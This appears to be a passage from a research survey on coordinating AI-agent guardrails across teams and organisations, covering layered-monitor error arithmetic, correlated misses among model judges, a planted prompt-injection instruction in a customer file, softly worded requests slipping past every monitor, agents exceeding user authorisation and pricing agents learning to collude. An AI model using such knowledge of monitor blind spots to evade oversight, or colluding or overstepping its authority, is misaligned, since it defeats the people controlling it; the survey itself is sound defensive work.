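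The format also has no list for content that a reply must include, so the mail team could only enter full account numbers as permitted content. The tool should then report a permission conflict with the records team's ban. That report would understate the problem, because it would present the full number as optional when the mail team's guardrail rejects every message without one.

Baracaldo and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the tool and advise domain experts to verify its output. They describe how a group of six did the same work by hand. Five specialists from fields such as law, cybersecurity and AI discussed draft policies for 102 risks, and a sixth person with authority in the organisation decided which to approve. The discussion reduced the 102 policies to 80. The group also removed duplicates and regrouped overlapping risks, so the number of conflicts can't be inferred from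 that reduction. The time the group spent looking for conflicts and overlaps led IBM to build the tool. IBM could test it by running it on the 102 drafts and comparing its findings with the group's.

### Conflicts between code and classifiers

Conflicts between a coded rule and a classifier are especially hard to settle. In the September 2026 survey, Baracaldo describes several approaches in current use. Some systems have fixed precedence rules, such as letting a denial override an approval. Others have agents vote or have a language model resolve the disagreement. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for steering conversations, selects the policy whose text is most similar to the user's request. Baracaldo concludes that none of these approaches offers formal guarantees when the policies are enforced in different ways.

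Two guardrails can conflict when a customer asks for their own address. An access rule written in code always lets customers read their own data, but a classifier that looks for personal information may flag the address in one reply and miss it in another with slightly different wording. If any denial overrides an approval, the method for combining the verdicts is completely predictable, but the company still can't prove that the customer will get the address. If the access rule overrides the classifier, the customer always gets the address, but the classifier no longer protects any reply that the access rule permits. Choosing a policy by its similarity to the question adds more uncertainty, because a rephrased question may select a different policy.

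Baracaldo's conclusion is slightly too broad. The company can guarantee that a coded ban on exporting customer data will hold, whatever the classifier decides, if denials override approvals, every export passes through the check, and the code identifies exports correctly. It still can't guarantee that a legitimate email will go out, because any classifier along the way may block it.

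## How errors add up when several guardrails check the same work

A company that doesn't fully trust any one guardrail can have several check the same work. If each can block an action by itself, every added guardrail can stop harmful actions that the others miss, but it can also block legitimate ones by mistake, even when no two rules contradict each other.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose *n* guardrails check the same event and their errors are independent, meaning that one guardrail's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. If each wrongly blocks a fraction *p* of legitimate events, a legitimate event passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A harmful event gets through only if every guardrail misses it. Two guardrails with miss rates *q₁* and *q₂* both miss it with probability *q₁q₂*, and *n* guardrails with the same miss rate *q* all miss it with probability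 *qⁿ*.

The table uses a false refusal rate of 3% and a miss rate of 10%.

| Guardrails | Legitimate events that pass | Harmful events that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 10% |
| 2 | 94% | 1% |
| 4 | 89% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 78% | 1 in 100 million |

Eight guardrails would block more than a fifth of legitimate work, which a company might accept in return for missing one harmful event in 100 million. But that figure assumes that the guardrails err independently and that each behaves in the group as it does alone.

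If two guardrails tend to miss the same events, their joint miss rate is higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

*joint miss rate = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two guardrails' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If each guardrail misses 10% of errors and *ρ* is 0.4, both miss 4.6% of errors, instead of the 1% they would both miss if *ρ* were 0.

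When guardrails make the same mistakes, they miss more harmful events between them but produce fewer false refusals. Two guardrails that each block 3% of legitimate events together block 5.9% if their errors are independent, but only 3% if their errors are identical. A company is therefore better off if its guardrails miss different harmful events but wrongly block the same legitimate ones.

### Model judges that miss the same actions

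Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the independence assumption on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One guardrail was a set of 174 text-pattern rules that ordinary code checked against each proposed action. The other four were language models acting as judges. The table shows two of the guardrail pairs. A verdict that sends the action to a person counts as a catch.

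| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The rules and the judge together missed about as many actions as they would if their errors were independent, while the two judges together missed almost five times as many as independence predicts. Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers. For the two judges, 5.2% is roughly 10.5% raised to the power of 1.3, so the pair is worth about 1.3 layers. When verdicts that send the action to a person counted as misses, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since a DeepSeek judge's misses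 overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the misses of judges from a single company overlapped with each other.

Part of the overlap probably arises because some actions are hard for any model to judge. Suppose half the cases are hard, and each judge misses 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, or 10.5% overall. Even if two judges' errors are independent within each group, both miss 2.0% of all cases, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent overall. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method, and warns against treating the rest as proof of a shared flaw. A shared weakness on disguised commands did not fit the data, because two judges missed those together less often than other commands. The rules' misses probably overlap less with the judges' because a rule misses a command that nobody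 listed, even if a model would easily see the danger.

A guardrail's own miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the others. When verdicts that send an action to a person count as misses, adding the rules to three judges caught 17 to 28 more harmful actions, depending on the judges, while adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

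Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether sending a harmful action to a person counted as catching it. One judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure applies only if somebody reviews those actions and stops them.

Yang's data showed no clear link between the misses of rules and judges, but this does not establish that they are independent. People or models wrote the test actions, and no attacker adapted to the guardrails. An attacker who knew the rules could write a command that none of them matches. The rules' developers had also used many of the test cases to improve the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from areas they didn't cover, such as cloud identity. Every guardrail missed most cases in another team's collection of risky code, and the overlap between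 the rules' and judges' misses there was about halfway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap.

Overlapping misses also weaken layers when a company limits total false refusals. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. With a limit of 1% false refusals on harmless prompts, the best single monitor let 153 requests through. All seven together let 184 through under the same limit, because each had to be less strict to keep the total at 1%. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne found that the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softly worded requests can get past all of them.

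### When one safeguard changes what another sees

The second assumption fails when a guardrail alters the work instead of only inspecting it. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model. Five only inspect: two filters examine the prompt's text, a classifier checks the prompt and the response, and two probes read the model's internal activity. The other two change how the model answers. One adds an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse. The other makes four copies of the prompt, alters a tenth of the characters in each, has the model respond to each copy, and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever is more common.

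Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on two sets of harmless prompts. They counted every unanswered prompt as a false refusal, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model declined to answer.

| Arrangement | Refused, 100 prompts | Refused, 400 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Added instruction alone, the highest single rate | 39% | 86% |
| At least one of the seven refuses when each runs alone | 60% | 90% |
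| Prediction if the seven err independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

A company that tested each safeguard separately and added up the refusals would expect the assembled system to refuse 60 of the first 100 prompts. The system refused all 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how the model answers. The model might answer a prompt when only the instruction is added or only the characters are altered, yet refuse it when both changes apply. Alotaibi and Ahmed also say that the probes check a response that other safeguards have already altered, but elsewhere they describe the probes as checking the original prompt. The system still refused 82% of prompts without the classifier, so the classifier was not the main cause.

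The safeguards were not independent, even though the 83% is close to the 81% expected from independent safeguards. They refused many of the same prompts, so their separate refusals covered only 60% of prompts rather than 81%. Part of this overlap arose because the model refused 8% of the prompts even without a safeguard. Interactions between the safeguards then raised the total to 83%.

These percentages don't predict results for agents, because Vicuna is an old model and the test used single prompts, the first 100 of which were written as harmless counterparts of harmful ones. A newer model might answer far more of these prompts. The experiment also couldn't measure how the safeguards interacted in a second model, Llama-2, because Llama-2 refused every prompt once all seven were running.

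The same interaction can still occur whenever an agent's guardrail edits text that another guardrail checks. If the lookup tool masks account numbers, a classifier at the sending tool receives emails that differ from those its team tested it on. It might stop blocking legitimate summaries, or it might miss a disclosure because the number that revealed the topic is masked. A company can discover these effects only by testing the assembled system.

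### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate guardrail can be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful events are usually rare. Let *h* be the fraction of events that are harmful, *c* the fraction of harmful events the guardrail catches, and *p* its false refusal rate. The fraction of its blocks that are correct is

*ch / (ch + p(1 − h))*

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) applies this formula to AI judges that compare a tool call with the user's task. The best single judge, GPT-4o-mini, caught 93.0% of harmful calls in a Chinese test set and wrongly blocked 3.2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 calls are harmful, it blocks 93 of those and about 317 harmless calls, so only 22.7% of its blocks are correct.

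| Judge and test set | Correct blocks if 50% of calls are harmful | If 5% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 96.7% | 60.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 88.6% | 29.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 98.0% | 71.8% | 32.8% |

Within each row, the judge's accuracy stays the same and only the share of harmful calls changes. For the Chinese test set, false alarms outnumber correct blocks when fewer than about 3.3% of calls are harmful. A benchmark in which half the cases are harmful can therefore make a guardrail's alarms look much more reliable than they will be in use.

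Ge assumed the 1% figure instead of measuring it, and GPT-4o-mini both generated and judged the test cases. But the pattern also appears in *StepShield* (2026), a test of guardrails for agents that go beyond their instructions. There, 8.1% of cases were harmful, and about 60% of a model judge's alarms were correct. A guardrail based on text patterns wrongly flagged 78% of harmless cases, and only about 9% of its alarms were correct.

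The last row of Ge's table combines two judges differently. GPT-4o-mini reviews only the calls that Qwen3.5-9B flags for blocking, and the software blocks a call only if both judges agree. If their errors are independent, the combined false refusal rate is *p₁p₂*, but the miss rate rises to 1 − (1 − *q₁*)(1 − *q₂*), because a miss by either judge lets a harmful call through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the effect in a product. A fast filter checks each action that needs review, and a slower stage reasons about the ones it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of agents exceeding what the user had authorised, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. At those final rates, about two-thirds of blocks would be correct if 1% of actions were harmful, but about one in six if 0.1% were.

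*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for government chatbots, aims to avoid false refusals without requiring two guardrails to agree on every block. It estimates that its layers would wrongly refuse 7.8% of enquiries if each could block alone, a rate it describes as unacceptable for a public service. The estimate falls below 3% if an alarm from a single layer raises a risk score instead of blocking the enquiry. Neither figure was measured, and the design could miss a harmful enquiry that only one layer detects.

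Sending alarms to a person creates another source of error. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% rejected the dangerous action. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with its automatic reviewer, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Still, if several agents send routine approval requests to the same employee, the employee may become less likely to notice a dangerous one.

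### What a false refusal costs

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ applies when one false refusal ends the task. If the agent can try again, the loss may be much smaller. With eight guardrails that each wrongly block 3% of attempts, allowing one retry at each raises the share of legitimate tasks that get through from 78% to about 99.3%, assuming the outcome of each retry is independent of the first attempt.

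Coding agents can sometimes recover from false alarms. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests in which a supervisor could reject their work. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced completion by at most 2 percentage points, but wrongly rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of supervision. Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to take over.

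A retry helps little if the same text triggers the same refusal again. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to resist malicious instructions also refused harmless steps. They refused again when the software retried with the same wording, and the share of tasks that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%. A retry can help when a model judge gives inconsistent verdicts on a borderline email, since it may allow the email on the second attempt.

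Corrections can also damage good work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a check that prompts an agent to correct a step. Let *s* be the chance that the step is right before the check. The check flags a wrong step with probability *c*, and the agent then repairs it with probability *r*. It flags a correct step with probability *f*, and the agent then spoils it with probability *b*. The chance that the step is right afterwards is

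*s′ = s(1 − fb) + (1 − s)cr*

The check helps only if it leads the agent to fix more steps than it spoils, which means (1 − *s*)*cr* must be greater than *sfb*. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time (*s*), and the check flags 80% of errors (*c*), of which the agent repairs three-quarters (*r*). The check also flags 10% of correct steps (*f*). If the agent spoils a fifth of those (*b*), the chance of completing ten steps correctly rises from 60% without the check to 67% with it. If the agent spoils half, the chance falls to 50%, which is worse than having no check.

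### When the checks belong to successive agents

No one appears to have measured how these errors add up across agents configured by different teams, so this part is inference. In the studies of layered guardrails, several guardrails checked the same prompt or action. In a chain of agents, each team usually checks its own agent's events, which changes how both misses and false refusals add up, though in different ways.

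A legitimate task has to pass every guardrail. If eight teams each accept a false refusal rate of 3%, and a refusal ends the task, about 22% of legitimate tasks fail. Each team still sees a rate of about 3% in its own log, because a task that one agent blocks never reaches the next. The team that deals with users might learn the total from complaints, but no other team has a reason to calculate it.

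A harmful event may pass through only one of those eight guardrails. In the customer-service example, a misdirected email goes through the sending tool, so the checks on the customer's request and the lookup don't cover it. If the sending tool's guardrail misses 10% of such emails, 10% are sent. The other seven guardrails add false refusals to the task without reducing that figure.

Even when two teams check the same event, they may miss some of the same errors. Teams that choose their classifiers separately could easily pick the same model, or two models that perform poorly on the same cases. Each team might also relax its own guardrail because it expects the other team's to catch what its own misses.

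Earlier checks also make later alarms less reliable. Suppose a second judge, independent of Ge's best one and equally accurate, checks the calls that Ge's judge allowed. About 9,600 of the original 10,000 calls remain, and only about 7 of them are harmful. The second judge catches 6 or 7 of those and wrongly blocks about 307 harmless calls, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. Its owner might reasonably decide that it is useless and loosen it, without knowing that the low figure depends on another team's guardrail staying as it is.

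Real chains won't follow these formulas exactly. *Maat* (2026), a system for checking handoffs, treats multiplying success rates as "useful only as intuition", because later agents reuse what earlier ones produced. An early error can affect every step after it. One false refusal could also cause several more, for example if the records agent leaves out a blocked field and the mail agent's guardrail then rejects the incomplete summary.

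Keeping total false refusals below 5% across eight independent guardrails, with no retries, requires each to wrongly block no more than about 0.64% of legitimate events. A team that sees only its own 3% false refusal rate cannot tell that it is nearly five times this limit.

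## Coordinating configuration within one organisation

A company that governs all its agents can set such a limit for every team, just as it can decide whether account summaries include full account numbers. It first has to decide which guardrail settings to set centrally and which to leave to the teams.

### Local, central and mixed configuration

An organisation can let each team configure its own agent, set one policy for all agents, or set a common minimum for all agents and let teams add their own rules.

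| Arrangement | Fit with each agent's job | Speed of change | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team configures its own agent | Close, because the team knows the work | Fast for one agent, slow for a change that every agent needs | Left to chance |
| One policy for every agent | Loose, because the same rule has to suit every job | One edit reaches every agent, but a team with a local problem has to wait for the policy's owner | High, even for mistakes |
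| Common minimum with local additions | Close, unless the minimum is too strict for some jobs | Fast for additions, slower for the minimum | High for the minimum only |

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026), a security review, describes a hypothetical manager agent that reasons that high-priority tasks can skip validation, while its workers require it. Each is consistent by itself, and no agent notices the contradiction. A language model proposed about 1,700 threats for the review, and a specialist checked them for plausibility. The figures in the scenarios, such as two agents that each seem to have spare capacity but together run at 97%, appear to be illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how often such problems occur.

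*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined τ³, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. An airline's policy in the benchmark left unclear whether an agent may propose a cabin upgrade to get around a ban on changing a ticket. The benchmark's developers settled this separately for each task and gave two tasks opposite answers. Adding one sentence to the shared policy would have covered both tasks by allowing the agent to propose the upgrade only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

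Both local answers were right, because one customer asked for the upgrade and the other refused it. A central rule that banned the suggestion for every customer would have been consistent but wrong for the first one. A central rule therefore has to include the conditions the local answers depended on, and its owner may have to learn them from the teams.

Some limits work only if agents share a record. If a company allows each customer at most $500 in refunds a week and several agents can issue them, no agent's own guardrail has access to the total. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a policy engine for such cases. Before each action, the engine calculates the probability of a violation using the agent's identity, the steps taken so far, the proposed action and information shared across all agents. The company calibrates the engine to keep the expected number of violations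 within a set limit.

Applying rules across a whole session instead of locally can also increase false refusals. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which proposes central rules for groups of agents, compared several guardrails on 200 cases. When one existing tool applied rules locally, it blocked 17% of attacks and no legitimate actions. When it applied rules across the whole session, it blocked 95% of attacks but also 23% of legitimate actions (11 of 47). With so few legitimate actions tested, the true rate could be quite different.

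A central gateway can also miss some of what agents do. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) tested a system that traces data from agent to agent. On 5,000 synthetic test cases, the system scored 98.3% on the paper's main measure of enforcement, compared with 89.4% for central gateways. The test covered only four types of violation.

A common minimum with local additions probably best suits the company with the front, records and mail agents. The minimum could forbid full account numbers in outgoing email and require approval for new addresses, and each team could add checks for its own work. Companies often allow only additions that tighten the minimum, so that no team can weaken it. But the mail team's rule requiring a full account number also counts as tightening, because it blocks more messages. Someone still has to check each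 addition for conflicts with the minimum before it takes effect.

### How MAS-Guard checks a message

Oracle's *MAS-Guard*, published in October 2026, is a detailed design for a mixed arrangement. The owner of the whole application writes a charter for each agent's role. The charter sets out the agent's objective and capabilities, the message formats it may receive and send, and the content and topics that are off limits. A registry links each running agent to a charter, and agents with the same role can share one. The central configuration also lists permitted and forbidden routes between agents and determines what happens on unlisted routes.

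Before the agents start, the software checks for errors such as a missing charter or a route that is both permitted and forbidden. It doesn't check whether the topics in two charters contradict each other. If the records agent's charter banned full account numbers and the mail agent's charter accepted only messages that contain one, the system would start normally and then block every summary. However, one owner is responsible for both charters and has a chance to notice the conflict.

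Suppose the records agent hands the mail agent a summary for Ana's accountant. The table compares this message with one that also asks the mail agent to copy a second address, an instruction someone planted in Ana's file.

| Check | Intended message | Message with a second address |
|---|---|---|
| Registry: both agents have charters | Pass | Pass |
| Route: the records agent may write to the mail agent | Pass | Pass |
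| Format: both charters accept this type of message | Pass | Pass |
| Prohibited content, such as passwords or shell commands | None found | None found |
| Capabilities: the message isn't, for example, a forbidden broadcast to all agents | Pass | Pass |
| Topic: a language model compares the message with both charters | Pass | Violation, because Ana didn't name the second recipient |
| Verdict | Allow | Block |

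Ordinary code can check the registry, route, format and capabilities. Pattern scanners or classifiers check for prohibited content. Only the topic check needs a language model to interpret the message. That model can recognise the second address as unauthorised only if its input also includes Ana's request.

The format check is fairly weak because it covers only the declared type, such as plain text or JSON (a common format for structured data). It wouldn't detect an empty field, so it can't replace the fixed-field forms that Reid and colleagues recommend.

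MAS-Guard has four verdicts: allow, ask for confirmation, block, and "reflect", which gives the agent feedback so it can correct its course. If checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies. But if checks miss the deadline, the software cancels the unfinished ones and lets the message through.

Agents whose software allows it also get three local guardrails, each a language model with its own instructions. Two look for attempts to manipulate the agent, one in users' messages and the other in tool results. The one that checks tool results might have caught the planted instruction before the records agent read it. The third guardrail checks tool calls that could change something and asks for confirmation if a call doesn't serve the user's intent.

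This third guardrail checks the kind of action. Oracle says it is not meant to check whether the action's details are correct or its destination is right. If the mail agent mistypes the accountant's address, the guardrail may well allow the email because Ana did ask for one, so the company still needs the sending tool to check the recipient.

The owner also has to choose carefully which content to prohibit. One setting bans personal information, but every account summary contains some. Oracle avoided such broad categories on a benchmark whose legitimate tasks involved medical and financial data. For account numbers, the owner could describe the forbidden data in words and rely on a model to recognise it, but masking the numbers in the lookup tool is safer.

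### How well MAS-Guard worked

Oracle tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three agent models and compared it with eight other defences and with unguarded agents. MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%.

| Agent model | Attack success, unguarded | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Utility, unguarded | Lowest acceptable utility | Utility, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 47.9% | 48.4% |
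| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |

Utility is the agents' average score on legitimate tasks. Oracle included it because a defence could stop every attack simply by blocking everything. A defence meets the utility criterion if its score is no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval around the unguarded score. For GPT-5.6-Terra, that interval is 50.0% plus or minus 2.1 points, so the lowest acceptable score is 47.9%. MAS-Guard met the criterion with all three models. With GPT-5.6-Terra, AgentDoG, a rival defence that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, cut attack success to 13.0% but also reduced utility to 25.5%.

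The criterion permits a small loss and is easier to meet with fewer tasks, because the interval is wider. One benchmark had only 99 legitimate tasks, so a defence could lose more than eight points on it and still pass.

One legitimate task required a database agent to retrieve department names and a notification agent to email them to an authorised address. MAS-Guard allowed every step. A newer version of AgentDoG blocked the internal message containing the names, but the notification agent still sent an email saying the data were unavailable. A company that counted only sent emails would record this as a success. Oracle chose the case because a rival failed on it, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

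MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success rate with each model, but FIDES, a defence that hides untrusted data from the model planning the work, did better on two multi-agent benchmarks. On one of them, with GPT-5.6-Terra, attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases against FIDES and 11.0% against MAS-Guard. FIDES met the utility criterion on both benchmarks but failed it overall.

Oracle also tested the system on GPT-5.6-Terra with parts switched off, to see what each part contributed. In the table, "fixed checks" are the checks of routes, formats and capabilities, and "topic checks" are the model's comparisons with the charters. The last column is calculated from the published results for the four multi-agent benchmarks, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

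| Active parts | Attack success, all six benchmarks | Attack success, four multi-agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% |
| Fixed checks | 26.4% | 13.3% |
| Topic checks | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| Local guardrails | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Local guardrails and topic checks | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| All | 4.8% | 5.0% |

More than half of the attacks targeted a single agent, so the overall figures mainly reflect the local guardrails. When several agents worked together, the topic checks contributed much more. In one test, an attacker posing as a director of online learning expanded a quiz for one student into a request for every student's records. The request had a valid format and passed the local guardrails, but the topic check blocked it because it went beyond the original task.

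The topic checks used charters tailored to the benchmarks, which a company might not be able to provide. For one benchmark, the charters listed the data fields that each case allowed and prohibited. For another, they covered the kinds of attack it included. A general charter written before anyone knows the task would probably catch less. The fixed checks may have contributed little because most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. They are still useful for strict limits, such as preventing the records agent from ever contacting an outside email service.

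OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the charters and central configurations from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, which were separate from the test cases. Oracle didn't change the configurations once testing began. This use of Codex suggests that a company could get a first draft with little work, though Oracle says developers must review and maintain the result. Because Codex drafted all the charters, the experiment didn't test whether separate teams could coordinate their rules.

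The design also assumes that the orchestration layer, the software that passes work between agents, is trustworthy and lets the guardrails see and stop messages. MAS-Guard can check only an opaque agent's inputs and outputs. If the agent has already made a harmful tool call internally, blocking its reply won't undo the damage.

### Separate limits and shared security rules

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. A registry stores versioned lists of what each agent may discuss and do, and the agent's team can edit them. All the agents also share a separate central blocklist of common attacks, such as attempts to override an agent's instructions, so an attack pattern added once applies to every agent. One language model serves as the classifier for many agents, using the lists of whichever agent it is checking.

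Pal and colleagues varied the information the classifier received in tests on 2,000 messages to and from four simulated assistants. An out-of-scope request, such as asking a banking assistant to book a hotel, may be harmless but isn't part of the agent's job.

| Information given to the classifier | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
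| List of what to block | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised list of what to allow | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A company that maintains only a central blocklist should expect to miss most out-of-scope requests, because a list of forbidden behaviour doesn't describe an agent's job. Adding the blocklist to the agent's own list reduced misses from 4.7% to 2.0%, but it more than doubled false refusals. The extra refusals may be worth accepting for an agent that moves money, but a nuisance for one that recommends restaurants.

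The messages were mostly synthetic. Uber reports false refusals below 1% and misses below 2% across its agents in production. These figures cover only users' messages and final replies, because Persona Guardrail doesn't check the tool calls in between. In the customer-service example, it would leave the database lookup and the outgoing email unchecked. The company could copy the registry and avoid this gap by also storing the rules for each agent's tools in it.

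### When one mistake reaches every agent

The main objection to a central policy service is that it turns a local mistake into a company-wide one. If someone redefines "external recipient" in the shared rules to exclude business partners, every agent that relies on the definition can send partners data that it previously had to withhold. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty describe a similar danger with a shared registry of models, where an attacker who adds a compromised version can reach all the agents that automatically load any version within a certain range. The operator's honesty also matters. In the simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a central host prevented crime only while it was honest.

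Companies can limit the damage by releasing changes in stages. At Uber, a team edits a copy of the active policy, never the policy itself, and tests the copy on clear-cut examples, known attacks and messages sampled from real use. Once a person approves it, the new version runs in shadow mode, in which the software records its verdicts without acting on them. It then applies to a limited share of traffic before becoming the active policy. If it causes problems, Uber can restore the previous version without redeploying the software that runs the classifier.

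Shadow mode is less informative when guardrails affect one another. If the records team tests a new masking rule in shadow mode, the software logs what the rule would mask but still passes on the full account number. The mail agent's guardrail therefore keeps accepting the summaries and starts rejecting them only when the masking takes effect. The company also has to test the agents together while the rule is switched on.

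A limited release can also take a while to reveal a rare mistake. Suppose a company handles 10,000 tasks a day and applies a new policy to 5% of them. If the policy wrongly blocks one task in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 39% on the first day and 97% within a week. A rule that wrongly allows something is harder to notice because it produces no refusals for people to complain about. Restoring the old policy also won't recall emails already sent.

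Staged release can also leave some agents applying an old rule while others apply its replacement, a problem Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty warn about. For example, the records agent might stop masking account numbers because the new policy gives that job to the mail agent, which still follows the old policy. The company can avoid this by choosing a policy version when a task starts and using it for every agent in that task. However, the sending tool should always check Ana's current permissions, even if the task began under an older policy.

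Local guardrails also limit the damage if they keep working when the central rules are wrong or unavailable. The MAS-Guard results give a rough idea of how much protection would remain. Local guardrails alone provided nearly nine-tenths of the full system's reduction in attack success across all six benchmarks, but only about a third on the multi-agent benchmarks. They are therefore a poor substitute for central checks on work that passes between agents.

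These checks also have to be independent of the central service. If the sending tool's check loads its definition of "external" from the same registry, the mistake about business partners affects it too. Uber's separate regions help when equipment in one fails, but they don't protect against a bad policy that Uber has distributed to every region. For actions that are hard to undo, the mail team could keep a short rule in the sending tool itself that no central update can loosen, such as requiring approval for every new address.

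## Coordinating configuration between organisations

A company cannot add a rule to another organisation's agent or check whether the agent already has it. Suppose Ana's accountant works at a firm whose agent receives account summaries, requests missing documents and prepares tax returns. The company still controls the front, records and mail agents, but the joint configuration now includes the accounting firm's guardrails.

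### What changes at the boundary

The company can't see inside the firm's agent and, as Reid and colleagues point out, can't even run a copy of such an agent in a test environment. If the agent can forward documents to a tax-software vendor, the company may not find out unless the firm mentions it.

Like the records and mail teams, the two organisations may define a word differently, even in a form with fixed fields. The company might use "authorised" to mean that Ana approved this particular summary, while the firm might use it to mean that she once signed a general agreement. Each agent correctly follows its own organisation's definition, so neither organisation's guardrails detect an error.

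Each organisation also keeps its own logs. If Ben's transactions appear in Ana's tax return, the company's log has an entry for an outgoing email and the firm's log has one for an incoming document. An investigator may be unable to match the two entries unless both logs use the same identifier for the task.

Finally, the company can't take back information once it has reached the firm. If the firm receives the wrong summary, the company has to rely on the firm's cooperation, their contract or the courts, all of which are much slower than the agents.

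### Who can apply each control

When organisations share a framework, an agreement binds the organisations, and their agents exchange messages over common infrastructure. The table sorts controls from Reid and colleagues by who can apply them.

| Difficulty | What one organisation can do alone | What a shared framework can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque agents | Treat their messages as untrusted; limit which agents its own may deal with and how much is at stake | Require disclosure and joint tests |
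| Different meanings | Use fixed fields; have its agent ask when something is unclear | Define terms, enforce message formats and name someone to settle disputes |
| Separate logs | Record its own agents' actions | Provide shared identities and a log that reveals tampering; require signed records and incident reports |
| Irreversible actions | Require human approval; replace sensitive data with placeholders | Make both agents confirm the terms; impose a cooling-off period |

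With placeholders, an agent handles only a label such as "customer number". Separate software fills in the real value when the message leaves, and only in fields that the recipient is allowed to see. This limits what data the receiving firm gets, but not what its agent does with the data afterwards.

Signed records have a similar limit. If the firm signs an entry stating that its agent deleted a document, it can't later deny having said so, but the signature doesn't prove that the agent deleted the document.

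Some controls work only if the framework makes them compulsory. Pricing agents in a marketplace may learn to keep prices high without being instructed to. Their owners profit from this, so they have little reason to monitor for collusion unless the marketplace requires it.

In an open environment, no framework can require anything. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation can either restrict its own agent to narrow tasks or adopt voluntary standards and look for other agents that follow them.

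Several controls have no organisation to provide them. Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer comparable to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. Without a central issuer, there is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been withdrawn. Short-lived credentials reduce this problem but don't suit long-running agents well.

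Reputation scores can't fill the gap while one party can register many agents that praise one another. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. No standards body has brought platform operators together to plan how to halt a failure that spreads across their platforms. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered such a halt would have legal protection.

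### What partners could agree

Reid and colleagues include configuration conditions, dispute resolution and liability among the matters an agreement can cover. The company and the accountancy firm might use clauses like these:

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Common minimum | Neither agent sends customer data to a third party until a person has approved the recipient |
| Shared definitions | "Authorised" means that the customer approved this document for this recipient |
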